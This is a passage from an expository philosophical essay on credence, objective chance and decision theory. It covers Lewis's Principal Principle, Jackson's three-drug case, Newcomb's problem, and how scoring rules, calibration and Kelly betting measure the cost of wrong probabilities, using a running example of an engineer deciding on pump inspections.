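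His argument rests on the difference between what makes someone act and what makes the act succeed. Mellor and Bradley say in a joint paper on conditionals that whether a person acts to bring something about depends on what she believes, but whether she succeeds depends on whether her beliefs are true. The engineer's credence of 0.05 explains why she skipped, but the chance of 0.2 determines how well skipping served her aim of keeping her losses down. An agent whose credences are consistent and well supported can still fail to maximize the benefit she can expect if those credences are inaccurate.

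Beebee and Papineau (1997), in *Probability as a Guide to Life*, give the example of Betty, who believes to degree 0.9 that any ordinary coin will land heads. She would stake £8 to win £1 on heads, because her credence gives the bet an expected gain of 10p. If the coin is fair, she loses £3.50 on average. She needn't have any false beliefs about chances, because believing something to degree 0.9 is different from believing that its chance is 0.9. Beebee and Papineau call her subjectively rational and her bets objectively inadvisable. They compare her to a smoker who wants to avoid cancer and so ought to stop, even if he has never heard that smoking causes it.

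If accuracy is what counts, it is not obvious why an agent should aim at the chances rather than the outcomes. Credences of 1 in whatever will happen and 0 in everything else would always pick the act that turns out best. Beebee and Papineau reject this standard because, if the world is not deterministic, nothing at the time of decision settles the outcome. But when something does settle it, the chance is already 0 or 1. If a hidden crack guarantees that the engineer's pump will fail, judging by the chances leads to the same choice as judging by the outcome. The 0.2 in the example must then be a probability relative to a description of the pump that omits the crack.

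### Lewis's Principal Principle

A link between credence and chance may seem enough to fault the engineer. David Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) draws the best-known statement of this link, the Principal Principle, from a series of questions about a coin due to be tossed at noon. Suppose someone is sure that the chance of heads is 50%, and remains sure after learning that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. Her credence in heads should still be 50%, because past tosses bear on the next one only by bearing on its chance. If a fairly reliable witness tells her in the afternoon that the coin landed heads, her credence should then be close to 100%, even though she hasn't changed her mind about what the chance was just before noon.

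Lewis calls evidence of the first kind admissible and the witness's report inadmissible. Admissible evidence affects beliefs about an outcome only through beliefs about its chance. Let *C* be any reasonable initial credence function, *X* the proposition that the chance of *A* at a given time is *x*, and *E* any evidence that is compatible with *X* and admissible at that time. Then

$$C(A \mid XE) = x$$

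Someone who is unsure of the chance should average over the possibilities:

$$C(A \mid E) = \sum_x x\; C(X_x \mid E)$$

In Lewis's example, a person has 27% credence that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%, so her credence in heads should be 62%.

The engineer can satisfy this principle and still be wrong about the pump. Suppose she gives a credence of 5/6 to the hypothesis that its chance of failing is 0.02 and 1/6 to the hypothesis that it is 0.2. Her credence that the pump will fail is then the weighted average, 0.05. She has considered the true chance, 0.2, and found it improbable. Lewis warns against reading the principle as requiring credence to equal the true chance, whatever that is. On that reading, everyone would believe to degree 50% that a fair coin will land heads, whether or not they think it is fair, which he calls absurd.

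Chances can also enter a decision theory without replacing credences. Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, describes a proposal in which the agent works out the expected utility of an option by the chances in each possible world and then averages these values by her credence in each world. For skipping, the engineer gets

$$\tfrac{5}{6}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-20) = -5$$

which is what she got from her credence of 0.05 directly. Beliefs about chances therefore don't give her a reason to inspect unless she assigns more weight to the higher one.

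Lewis requires more than consistency, since he restricts the principle to reasonable initial credences. He means partly that no genuine possibility should start with a credence of zero, because a person who starts there and learns by conditionalizing will reject that possibility whatever she sees. He doesn't try to analyse what else makes credences reasonable.

### Bradley's argument from choice to belief

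Lewis thought that his principle captured everything we know about chance. In Bradley's view it omits the way chance guides action. He proposes a principle for choices with one good outcome *G* and one bad outcome, when the agent is sure what the chances are. She should choose the act on which the good outcome has the higher conditional chance:

$$A \succsim A^* \iff ch(G \mid A) \ge ch(G \mid A^*)$$

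The symbol on the left means that *A* is at least as worthy of choice as *A\**. Suppose two workshops charge the same to overhaul a pump, and an engineer cares only whether the pump lasts the winter. If she knows that it has a 0.9 chance of lasting after an overhaul at the first workshop and a 0.8 chance after one at the second, she should use the first.

If we add that rational agents rank acts by expected utility, a form of Lewis's principle follows. Suppose that winning a bet has utility 1, losing it has utility 0, and betting on an event doesn't affect whether it happens. The chance of winning a bet on an event is then the chance of the event. Bradley's principle implies that a bet on *E* is at least as good as a bet on *F* exactly when *ch*(*E*) ≥ *ch*(*F*). Ranking by expected utility implies that it is at least as good exactly when the agent's credence in *E* is at least her credence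 in *F*. Her credences must therefore put events in the same order as their chances.

To get from the same order to the same numbers, Bradley assumes that any proposition can be divided into narrower ones. A spinner with five equal sectors shows why this helps. Someone who knows that each sector has a chance of 0.2 must rank bets on them equally, so her credence in each is 0.2. If she also knows that the pump's chance of failing is 0.2, she must rank a bet on failure equally with a bet on one sector, so her credence in failure is 0.2 as well. In general,

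$$P(X \mid Ch = ch) = ch(X)$$

where *P* is her credence function and *Ch* = *ch* is the proposition that the function *ch* gives the true chances.

Lewis, arguing in the other direction, held that the greater you think a ticket's chance of winning, the more you should believe it will win, and so the more you should be disposed to choose it. Bradley objects that this shows only that learning you hold the ticket would be good news, which is not always a reason to choose it. In an example he takes from Robert Nozick, a hereditary disease disposes people to academic careers, so becoming an academic is a sign of having it. Someone who would prefer an academic career should still choose it, because the choice can't affect what they inherited. Bradley concludes that chances must also measure what an act brings about, and that no principle about credence given the chances includes this requirement.

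He concedes that his own principle follows in turn from a stronger rule about belief, which says what to believe when supposing that one performs an act whose conditional chances one knows. So logic alone doesn't show that choice comes before belief. Part of the argument is still practical, because it assumes that a higher chance of something good is better than a lower one.

Bradley also thinks that Lewis's notion of admissible evidence is less useful than it seems. Suppose a patient has a 95% chance of surviving an operation, but only 50% if she has a certain allergic disposition, and she learns that she has it. Her credence in surviving should be 0.5. But her disposition is a past fact that bears on her survival through the chance of surviving, so it looks admissible by Lewis's description, and his formula would then keep her credence at 0.95. To avoid this, Lewis would have to count evidence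 as admissible only when the chance of the outcome is the same with it as without it. Bradley's version needs no such restriction, but he assumes that nobody is certain of something while thinking that its chance is below 1.

Arif Ahmed suggested a case that tests this assumption. Armour raises a soldier's chance of surviving a battle, but an infallible oracle tells him that he will either survive without armour or die wearing it. It seems he should leave the armour off, although he has a better chance with it. Bradley replies that once the soldier believes the oracle, he should think his chance of surviving in armour is zero. Someone who thinks an oracle can know more than can be known from the present chances will not accept this, and Bradley admits that his principle would then have exceptions.

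The engineer doesn't violate Bradley's principle either, because she isn't sure of the chance. Even if she were sure that it is 0.2, the principle wouldn't settle her choice, because inspecting gives her a better chance of losing no more than 10, while skipping the inspection gives her a better chance of losing nothing. She would also have to weigh the losses by expected utility, which favours inspecting. Both philosophers' principles guide her choice if she learns the chance, but neither shows that acting on 0.05 before then was irrational.

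### The man who will not eat

Extreme cases show the weakness of the first standard most clearly. A man is starving beside a plate of wholesome food because he is certain someone has poisoned it. He wants to live, believes one mouthful would kill him, and thinks he may be rescued if he holds out. By his own probabilities, refusing the food has a higher expected utility than eating it. His credences obey the probability axioms, and no set of bets guarantees him a loss. His refusal is therefore rational if rationality only requires acting on one's credences.

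Lewis's ban on initial credences of zero doesn't help much. It rules out this man's certainty if he has had it from the start, but a man who is 99.9% sure that the food is poisoned would also starve.

Defenders of consistency can reply that the theory doesn't tell him to starve. Their reply depends on the scope of the word "requires". The ruling can be read as "if he is certain the food is poisoned, rationality requires him to refuse it", in which case his certainty means he is required to refuse. It can also be read as "rationality requires that he refuse the food if he is certain it is poisoned", a form John Broome made familiar in his work on rational requirements. On this second reading, he can comply just as well by giving up his belief and eating. The requirement rules out only the combination of being certain that the food will kill him, wanting to live, and eating it anyway. That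 combination does seem to be a fault, even though this man would live if he ate.

In the same way, given what she stands to lose, the engineer must not combine a credence of 0.05 with inspecting or a credence of 0.2 with skipping, but she can combine 0.05 with skipping or 0.2 with inspecting. If her credence and her act don't fit together, either may need to change.

This answers the objection, but only because the theory now implies much less. It no longer implies that the engineer should skip, only that skipping fits her present credence. To find out whether she should keep that credence, she needs her evidence, which Savage's theorem can't supply because it applies equally to an engineer who has read her records and one who has ignored them.

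A remark of Lewis's suggests another reply for cases where someone can't give up the belief before he has to act. Lewis explains how a credence can be reasonable for a person who is unreasonably stubborn about chances by pointing out that a moral code can forbid all robbery and also say that anyone who robs should rob only the rich. A robber who follows the second rule has still broken the first. Likewise, the starving man may be doing the best thing for someone with a belief he should never have had. That description fits the engineer who ignored good records, but not the one who trusted misleading records, because she broke no rule of belief.

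### Three drugs and a hundred pumps

A case that Frank Jackson published in 1991 is a problem for the chance standard. A doctor, Jill, is treating a patient for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the condition without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which. Almost everyone agrees that she should prescribe A.

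If relief is worth 90, a complete cure 100 and death −1,000, A has an expected utility of 90. Jill thinks B and C are equally likely to be the cure, so each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450. But the drugs' chemistry has already settled which one cures, so by the chances one is worth 100 and the other −1,000. The best act by the chances is therefore to prescribe the drug that cures, which is 10 better than A. Jill is right to choose A even though she is certain that it isn't the best act by the chances.

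The store of indistinguishable pumps has the same structure. Suppose it holds a hundred, fifty with the 0.02 chance of failing and fifty with the 0.38 chance. The engineer's options for the whole store have these expected losses:

| Option | Expected loss by the chances |
|---|---|
| Inspect exactly the fifty bad pumps | 500 + 50 × 2 = 600 |
| Inspect all hundred | 1,000 |
| Inspect fifty picked at random | 500 + 25 × 2 + 25 × 38 = 1,500 on average |
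| Skip all hundred | 50 × 2 + 50 × 38 = 2,000 |

She could inspect one particular set of fifty pumps for an expected loss of only 600, but she doesn't know which fifty they are. She knows in advance that inspecting all the pumps is 400 worse than this best act. She should still inspect them all, because she could only guess which ones are bad.

The parallel holds only for the store as a whole. With a single pump, she doesn't know whether inspecting is the best act according to the chances, because the pump may be a bad one. The chance standard can therefore look harmless when we consider one pump at a time.

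Someone who holds the chance standard can say that "should" has two senses. In one sense Jill should prescribe the cure, and in the other she should do what makes sense given what she knows. Jackson's case doesn't refute this. But chance then measures only how good an act was, as it does in calculations of regret, and another standard determines what to choose. Jill can't follow the advice to prescribe whichever drug cures, and if she tries to by picking B or C, she has an even chance of killing her patient.

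Beebee and Papineau revise the chance standard. In their view, the right probability to act on is the objective probability of the outcome relative to what the agent knows about the situation. They imagine a machine that makes one of two devices at random. Each device prints "heads" or "tails", and the chance of "heads" is 0.8 with device A and 0.2 with device B. Alma offers you £2 to your £1 on "heads", and you can't tell which device is in front of you. On average the bet gains £1.40 with device A and loses 40p with device B, so if you had to act on the actual device's chance, you should accept with A and decline with B. Beebee and Papineau think it obvious that you should instead act on 0.5, the probability of "heads" given what you know, and accept, since the bet then gains 50p on average.

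For a pump that the engineer can't tell from the others in the mixed store, this probability is 0.2, so she should inspect. It is a fact about pumps of that description and holds whatever her records show, which is where the proposal differs from the evidential standard. If her records happen to show only 5 failures in 100 from such a store, she has evidence for 0.05. By Beebee and Papineau's standard, 0.2 is still the correct probability for her to act on, although she is in no position to know it. They accept this because they are asking which probabilities are right to act on, not which ones she is justified in adopting. If she acts on 0.05, her choice is mistaken, like that of the smoker who has never heard of the danger, but she has not reasoned badly.

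The evidential standard therefore fits the cases of Jill, the pumps and the starving man, but it needs an account of what evidence supports. The starving man's case distinguishes it from the first standard, because only his evidence counts against his refusal. Jackson's case does not, because Jill's credences match her evidence.

### Success as a test of decision theories

Another way to settle the matter would be to see which decision procedure works best. The idea comes from the dispute over Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. People who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Evidential decision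 theorists, who judge an act by what it indicates about outcomes, take one box. Causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it brings about, take both, and their opponents argue that their lower winnings count against their theory.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, denies that getting rich in Newcomb's problem vindicates the evidential theory, because its followers don't do as well in other problems. He proposes looking for theories whose followers get rich in Newcomb's problem and also do well elsewhere. This approach is attractive because success seems to be common ground, since people decide in order to get what they want, whatever they think about evidence and causes.

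But in Newcomb's problem the two sides already disagree about what doing better means. Causal theorists say that one-boxers were rich because the box they faced was full. Among players who faced the same contents, those who took both boxes always left with $1,000 more. One-boxers did better only if the comparison includes all the players.

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that the difficulty is general. They say that any way of making sense of "winning" leads one either to call a very wide range of beliefs and decisions rational or, unless one adds substantive assumptions, to pursue an objective unrelated to one's own goals.

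This can happen without any predictors, as in the engineer's problem. Always inspecting loses 10 per pump in any store, while always skipping inspection loses 2 per pump where pumps fail with chance 0.02 and 20 where they fail with chance 0.2. Wald's test for rejecting procedures rules out neither policy, because neither does worse in both stores. Minimising the maximum risk favours inspecting, but the engineer wanted to keep her losses low, not specifically to do well in the worst store.

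She could instead average over the stores. If *w* is the weight she gives to the bad store, skipping has the lower average loss when

$$2(1 - w) + 20w < 10$$

so when *w* is below about 0.44. But *w* is her probability of being in a bad store, and which probability she should use is what the test was supposed to settle. A record of how the two policies have done so far would help only if she assumes that the next store resembles the earlier ones. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles that don't rest on performance, such as Occam's razor or the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. With equal weights, skipping loses 11 on average and inspecting loses 10, so inspecting wins, but only because the engineer accepted the principle of indifference before she compared the results.

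## What a wrong probability costs, in one choice and over many

The engineer who skips a pump with a 0.2 chance of failing gives up an expected 10, whether or not she is rational. A short formula gives this loss and shows that a much larger error in probability can cause no loss.

### One choice between two acts

Some of what the engineer stands to lose doesn't depend on her choice. If the pump is going to fail, she loses at least 10, because inspecting it is the best she can do. If it is going to keep running, she can avoid any loss by skipping. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, subtracts unavoidable losses of this kind before he compares acts. For the pump, this leaves:

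| | Pump would fail | Pump would run |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 0 | 10 |
| Skip | 90 | 0 |

The two remaining losses add up to 100. Call this sum the stakes, *W*. The threshold *t* is the part of the stakes that a needless inspection loses, 10/100 = 0.1. In any choice of this kind, a needless precaution loses *tW* and a missing one loses (1 − *t*)*W*. If the chance of the event is *p*, the expected loss from omitting the precaution exceeds the expected loss from taking it by

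$$p(1-t)W - (1-p)tW = W(p-t)$$

When *p* is below *t*, this is negative, and the precaution is the worse act. An agent with credence *c* takes the precaution when *c* is above *t*. She therefore chooses the worse act when *t* lies between *c* and *p*, and her regret is

$$R = \begin{cases} W\,|p-t| & \text{if } t \text{ lies between } c \text{ and } p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a credence of 0.05 and a chance of 0.2, the engineer's regret is 100 × 0.1 = 10. If her credence is instead 0.15 and the chance is 0.9, her error is 0.75, five times as large. But both numbers are above 0.1, so she correctly inspects the pump and her regret is zero.

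Once her credence is on the wrong side of the threshold, its distance from the threshold makes no difference. She skips the pump at 0.09 just as she does at 0.001. Her loss depends on how far the chance is from the threshold, so it is small when the two are close. If the chance is 0.11 and her credence is 0.09, she loses only 1. A colleague with a credence of 0.5 about the same pump would be much less accurate, but he would inspect it and lose nothing. There is regret only if the threshold lies between *c* and *p*, so the regret can never exceed the stakes times the error, *W*|*p* − *c*|.

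Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove the same formula for groups of cases, replacing the chance with the frequency of the event among all cases with the same stated probability. They tested it on six models that estimate the probability that a text is hate speech, using fourteen datasets and eleven thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. For each combination, they used the formula to estimate the loss, then recalibrated the model and measured how much its decisions improved. The estimates accounted for most of the variation in the improvement from a standard recalibration method (*r*² = 0.88). Four common measures of calibration error predicted the improvement very poorly, because a model can be badly miscalibrated and still put nearly every text on the right side of the threshold.

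The formula also explains how an agent can make worse decisions by becoming more coherent. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* takes an example from earlier work. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is correctly 0.2, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Moving to them would make him more accurate however the coin landed, and nobody could offer him bets that guarantee a loss. But suppose he uses his credence in heads to choose between act F, which is worth 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and act G, which is worth −1 on heads and 6 on tails. He chooses F if that credence is above the threshold of 1/3. With a credence of 0.2 he chooses G, which has an expected value of 4.6 by the true chances, and with 0.5 he chooses F, which has an expected value of 3.8. The change moved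 his correct credence in heads across the threshold. He should have kept it and raised his credence in tails to 0.8.

Konek concludes that credences have practical value because of the acts they recommend, and that protection against guaranteed losses is a poor measure of that value. For any one decision, a range of credences in heads leads Joshua to the better act. But only a credence of 0.2, equal to the chance of heads, leads him to the better act wherever the threshold between acts falls.

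### From one threshold to many

People often form a credence before they know what they will use it for. The engineer's credence might later guide a decision about an inspection, a spare part or an insurance policy, each with its own threshold. Suppose the thresholds are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and the stakes are always 1. Her average regret is then the sum of |*p* − *t*| over the thresholds between her credence and the chance:

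$$\int_{\min(c,p)}^{\max(c,p)} |p-t|\,dt = \frac{(p-c)^2}{2}$$

A series of bets shows why the average loss grows with the square of the error. Suppose someone offers the engineer tickets that pay 1 if the pump fails, at prices drawn at random between 0 and 1. Her credence is 0.05 but the true chance is 0.2, so she wrongly refuses tickets priced between those two values. She makes this mistake on 15% of offers and misses an average expected gain of 0.075 each time, so her average loss per offer is 0.15 × 0.075 = 0.01125. If her error were twice as large, she would make mistakes twice as often and lose twice as much on each, on average, so her average loss per offer would be four times as large.

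With stakes of 100 and evenly spread thresholds, a credence of 0.05 when the chance is 0.2 leads to an average loss of 1.1, while a credence of 0.15 when the chance is 0.9 leads to an average loss of 28.1. The order is reversed in the pump decision, where the first error leads to a loss of 10 and the second to no loss.

The statistician Mark Schervish proved a general theorem of this kind in 1989, and Levinstein uses it to connect accuracy with practical success. The theorem concerns scoring rules, which give a credence a penalty that depends on whether the event happens. Let *m*(*q*) be the weight an agent puts on decisions with threshold *q*, which is the probability density of facing one multiplied by its expected stakes. If the event happens, an agent with credence *x* loses 1 − *q* per unit of stakes in each decision where her credence was too low for her to take the precaution. If it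 doesn't happen, she loses *q* in each decision where she took the precaution needlessly. Her expected penalties in the two cases are

$$g_1(x) = \int_x^1 (1-q)\,m(q)\,dq, \qquad g_0(x) = \int_0^x q\,m(q)\,dq$$

Schervish showed that these penalties always form a proper scoring rule, which means that no agent expects another credence to score better than her own. If she gives some weight to every range of thresholds, the rule is strictly proper, and she expects every other credence to score worse. Conversely, apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper scoring rule comes from some set of weights on decisions.

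The rules are proper because, at any threshold, the engineer's own credence leads her to the choice that she expects to lose less by. Using any other number therefore can't lower her expected loss over any mixture of decisions. It raises her expected loss if the mixture gives weight to any threshold between that number and her credence.

Equal weights give penalties of (1 − *x*)²/2 and *x*²/2. These are half the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a credence and the outcome. So the engineer's squared error in the earlier store example is twice her average loss from decisions with evenly spread thresholds and stakes of 1, after subtracting the losses that someone who foresaw every outcome would still have had.

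The weights 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which are large near 0 and 1, give the logarithmic score, where the penalty is −ln *x* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *x*) if it doesn't. With these weights, an agent who gives 0.05 to an event with chance 0.2 has an average regret of 0.140, and one who gives 0.45 to an event with chance 0.6 has an average regret of 0.045. Both errors are 0.15, so equal weights would give both agents the same average regret.

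Levinstein's examples show why the weights should vary. Most of his decisions about rain, such as whether to carry an umbrella or call off a picnic, depend on whether his credence is above or below about 0.5, so it hardly matters whether he gives rain 0.95 or 0.99. But he would pay a good deal for fire insurance if his credence that his house will burn down this year were 0.01, and much less if it were 0.0001. The difference between one in a million and one in ten million, however, would not change what he does.

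### Why accuracy pays

Levinstein developed this account as an alternative to accuracy-first epistemology, which holds that only accuracy makes credences good as credences. Accuracy-first epistemologists argue that credences should obey the probability axioms because, for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. James Joyce's proof of this relies on a strictly proper measure of accuracy, and it is hard to say why accuracy alone would require one.

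The most obvious measure of inaccuracy, the plain distance between a credence and the truth, isn't proper. Suppose someone will draw a ball at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. A person who gives each colour 1/3 is off by 2/3 for the colour drawn and by 1/3 for each of the others, a total error of 4/3. A person who gives every colour 0 is off by 1 for the colour drawn and by 0 for the others, a total error of 1. By this measure, the second person is more accurate whichever ball comes up, although she is certain that nobody will draw any of them.

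Levinstein starts from practical rationality instead. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, then asks how much she should expect to lose by deciding with one credence rather than another. By Schervish's theorem, a proper scoring rule gives this loss. This rules out the plain distance, which no mixture of decisions could produce. The choice between the Brier score and its rivals then depends on which decisions the agent expects to face, not on taste.

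The argument shows that credences closer to the chance reduce regret on average over a range of decisions. In a single decision, the more accurate of two credences can still lead to the worse act, as in the pump example with credences of 0.09 and 0.5 and a chance of 0.11. The average also may not describe the decisions an agent actually faces. If the engineer expects thresholds near 0.5 and most of them turn out to be near 0.1, she will have given too little attention to small probabilities.

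To keep things simple, Levinstein also assumes that neither the agent's act nor her credence affects whether the event happens, and that she gets no direct pleasure or pain from believing it. These assumptions suit a decision about an umbrella better than some decisions about machines. If the engineer's confidence in a pump makes her crew careless with it, her low credence in failure raises the chance of failure, and the formula no longer measures all the loss her credence causes.

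### Totals over many decisions

If the engineer makes the same mistake about a hundred pumps, she loses a total of 1,000 on average. This figure is calculated from chances, but Höltgen, who doubts that objective chances exist, gets a similar result without them. He proves that an agent who maximizes expected utility gets exactly the total utility she predicted if her predictions are calibrated on sets of equal utility.

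Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if event *i* happens and 0 if it doesn't, let *c*ᵢ be the agent's credence in it, and let *u*ᵢ(1) and *u*ᵢ(0) be her utilities in the two cases, given what she chose to do. To check whether she is calibrated, we collect all the events that would bring her a certain utility if they happened. The sum of her credences in them must equal the number that do happen. The same must hold for all the events that would bring her a certain utility by not happening. Then

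$$\sum_i \left[y_i u_i(1) + (1-y_i)u_i(0)\right] = \sum_i \left[c_i u_i(1) + (1-c_i)u_i(0)\right]$$

The left side is the utility she actually receives, and the right side is the total of her expected utilities. Höltgen proves the equation by grouping the terms on the left by utility. He then multiplies each utility by the number of times it occurs, and calibration lets him replace that number with the sum of the corresponding credences.

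Suppose the engineer has 200 pumps and gives half of them a 0.02 probability of failing and the other half 0.3. She skips the first half and inspects the second. She predicts a loss of 100 × 2 + 100 × 10 = 1,200. She loses exactly that if two of the skipped pumps fail, whichever two they are and whether or not their failure was already determined.

An engineer gives each of a hundred pumps a 0.05 probability of failing, but twenty of them are going to fail. She predicts a loss of 500 from skipping all the inspections and 1,000 from inspecting every pump. Inspecting does lose 1,000, but skipping loses 2,000. Only the loss from skipping depends on how many pumps fail, so only that prediction is wrong, but the error is enough to make her choose the wrong policy.

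Höltgen's condition is weaker in one way than ordinary calibration. Suppose the engineer gives fifty pumps a failure probability of 0.02 and another fifty 0.08, and skips inspecting all of them. Four pumps in the first group fail and one in the second. Her probabilities for the two groups were the wrong way round, but her predicted loss is correct because she expected five failures in total and there were five. Skipping was also the best decision for each group, because both failure frequencies are below her threshold of 0.1. The mistake would matter if an inspection cost 5, because she would then wrongly inspect the group with one failure and skip the group with four.

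An agent can also use the result to rank policies. If her predictions are calibrated in this way for each of two policies, the policy with the higher predicted total will have the higher actual total. When the utilities are the same in every case, ordinary calibration at each stated probability is enough to compare all policies that take the precaution when the stated probability is above some cut-off. The best cut-off for the engineer would then be 0.1, for her actual losses as well as her expected ones.

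But she can't use ordinary calibration to compare every possible policy. With ten pumps, there are 1,024 ways to choose which ones to inspect. One is to skip only the seventh pump, and her prediction for that policy is correct only if her credence that the pump will fail is exactly 1 if it does fail, or exactly 0 if it doesn't. Höltgen acknowledges that comparing all the policies this way would require perfect foresight. The best policy is to inspect exactly the pumps that would fail, and only someone with perfect foresight could know which those are.

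Small departures from calibration do limited damage. If three of the skipped pumps fail when the engineer expected two, her total is off by 100. Höltgen proves general bounds of this kind, and also allows for utilities that are only roughly equal. But predictions that have been calibrated so far may not stay calibrated. Suppose the engineer's average calibration error over a large population of pumps is 0.2. Höltgen shows that fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 pumps would have an error below 0.05, so few samples of that size would make her predictions look well calibrated. This helps her with future pumps only if they resemble a fair sample from the same population.

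The theorem does not establish whether the agent should care about the total. Someone who cared only about the worst single loss would inspect every pump with a credence of failure above 0, because if those credences are calibrated and there are enough pumps, some will fail.

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, connect these totals with scoring rules. They consider someone who receives a long series of forecasts and always does what would be best if each forecast were correct. Her shortfall is how much worse she does than if she had followed the best rule based only on the forecasts. The engineer with a hundred pumps at 0.05, for example, would have saved 10 per pump by inspecting whenever the forecast was 0.05. Foster and Hart prove that this shortfall always equals the miscalibration part of the forecaster's score, provided the scoring rule is the one that corresponds to the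 decision. They also prove that a forecasting method is calibrated in the long run if and only if it leaves no such shortfall for anyone with bounded utilities.

Each of these shortfalls is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier measure of miscalibration, so one method can serve people with very different aims. For choices between two acts, that constant is at most the stakes. With a calibration error of 0.15, the engineer could lose at most 15 per pump, and she actually loses 10. Gopalan and Hu survey related bounds for the decision in which a user would lose most by trusting the forecasts. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the user's average loss is between the square of the average calibration error and twice that error.

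### Calibration without information

These shortfalls measure only what an agent loses by taking her probabilities at face value. She can also lose by knowing too little. In the store with two equally common types of pump, whose chances of failure are 0.02 and 0.38, the engineer is perfectly calibrated at 0.2 and inspects every pump for 10. If she could tell the types apart, she would skip the good ones, at an expected loss of 2, and inspect the bad ones for 10. Her average loss would be

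$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 = 6$$

Telling the pumps apart is therefore worth 4 per pump, although it does nothing for her calibration, which was already perfect.

A miscalibrated agent can do better than a calibrated one. Suppose a colleague can recognize the two types of pump but exaggerates the danger of both, giving the good pumps a failure probability of 0.05 and the bad ones 0.6. She still skips all the good pumps and inspects all the bad ones, so she loses only 6 per pump. Her average squared error is also lower, at 0.152 against 0.16, because sorting the pumps reduces the error by more than her miscalibration adds.

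Foster and Hart divide a forecaster's score into a calibration part and a refinement part. The refinement part depends on how well the forecasts sort the cases, whatever numbers the forecaster attaches to them, and this sorting is the part that takes expertise. Someone who knows that events the colleague forecasts at 0.6 happen 38% of the time can treat her 0.6 as a signal and use 0.38 instead.

The value of sorting the pumps depends on the decision. If an inspection cost 1 and saved 99 when needed, the engineer would inspect both types anyway, so sorting them would gain her nothing. Sorting is worth most when the threshold is 0.2, the probability she assigns to every pump, where it saves 9 per pump. Levinstein uses scoring rules to measure the value of information for an agent who doesn't yet know which decision she will face. With stakes of 100 and evenly spread thresholds, sorting saves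 an average of 1.62 per pump.

Even the ranking of two calibrated forecasters can depend on the decision. Ruth and Tom work in a store where one pump in five fails. Ruth sorts the pumps into equal halves, which fail with frequencies of 0.02 and 0.38. Tom picks out one pump in ten, and 80% of these fail, while 13.3% of the rest do. Both state the correct frequency for each group. Tom has the better Brier score, 0.12 against 0.128. But at the usual threshold of 0.1, he inspects every pump and loses 10 per pump, while Ruth inspects only the half that fails more often and loses an average of 6. If an inspection cost 50, the threshold would be 0.5. Ruth would then inspect no pumps and lose an average of 20 per pump, while Tom would inspect only the tenth he picked out and lose an average of 17. Foster and Hart give a more abstract example, in which one of two perfectly calibrated series of forecasts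 is at least as refined as the other by the Brier score but less refined by a different proper score.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues calculate how much a calibrated agent could be losing because she lumps unlike cases together, even if she knows only how much the chances vary within each group. If *v* is the variance of the chances in a group and *f* is the frequency she correctly states for it, her average regret is at most

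$$\tfrac{1}{2}W\left(\sqrt{v+(f-t)^2} - |f-t|\right)$$

In the mixed store, *v* is 0.0324 and *f* is 0.2, so the upper limit is 5.3 per pump. The true figure is 4. The lower limit is 0, because the pumps could have this average and variance without any of them being below the threshold. For example, just under a quarter could have a 0.52 chance of failing and the rest exactly 0.1. Inspecting them all would then be as good as any other policy.

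Their experiments suggest that recalibration soon reaches the limit of how much it can improve decisions. Isotonic regression, one of the simplest methods, fits a rising curve from stated probabilities to frequencies. It improved decisions more than any other recalibration method they tried, including newer and more elaborate ones. Methods that also used the texts again, such as retraining the model's last layer, improved decisions further. Some of these took a great deal of computing time, in one case about ten million times as much as isotonic regression.

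Höltgen disagrees with Juan Perdomo and Benjamin Recht about how much calibration is worth without information. He cites them as holding that its value is in communication, because people who use a calibrated forecast agree on what its numbers mean. He replies that calibration also improves decisions. He argues that if two predictors sort cases equally well, the calibrated one guarantees better outcomes for people who act on its numbers and lets them predict a policy's results. The store example supports him, since even the uninformative 0.2 leads the engineer to inspect, which costs 10 per pump, while the miscalibrated 0.05 leads her to skip the inspection, which costs 20.

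### When losses compound

The engineer's losses on different pumps add up. A gambler who stakes a share of her money on each bet instead multiplies her wealth by each result, and a wrong credence affects how much she bets as well as whether she bets.

Suppose she can make a long series of even-money bets, on which she either doubles her stake or loses it, and she wins each one with chance *p*. If she always stakes a share *f* of her current wealth, the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

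$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

per bet. This is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed this way of betting in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Over a long enough series, someone who stakes this share will almost certainly finish ahead of anyone who always stakes a different one. It is also what expected utility theory recommends to an agent whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth.

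If the chance of winning is 0.55, she should stake 10%. But she has to work from her own credence, so she stakes 2*c* − 1. The table shows what happens if she wins 55 bets out of 100, as she will on average:

| Credence | Stake | Log growth per bet | Final wealth as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10% | +0.0050 | 1.65 |
| 0.60 | 20% | −0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0.65 | 30% | −0.0162 | 0.20 |

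With a credence of 0.65, she expects log growth of 0.0457 per bet, which would multiply her wealth by about 97 over the hundred bets. Instead, she loses four-fifths of her starting wealth, even though every bet was in her favour. A credence of 0.60 is enough to cancel all her growth.

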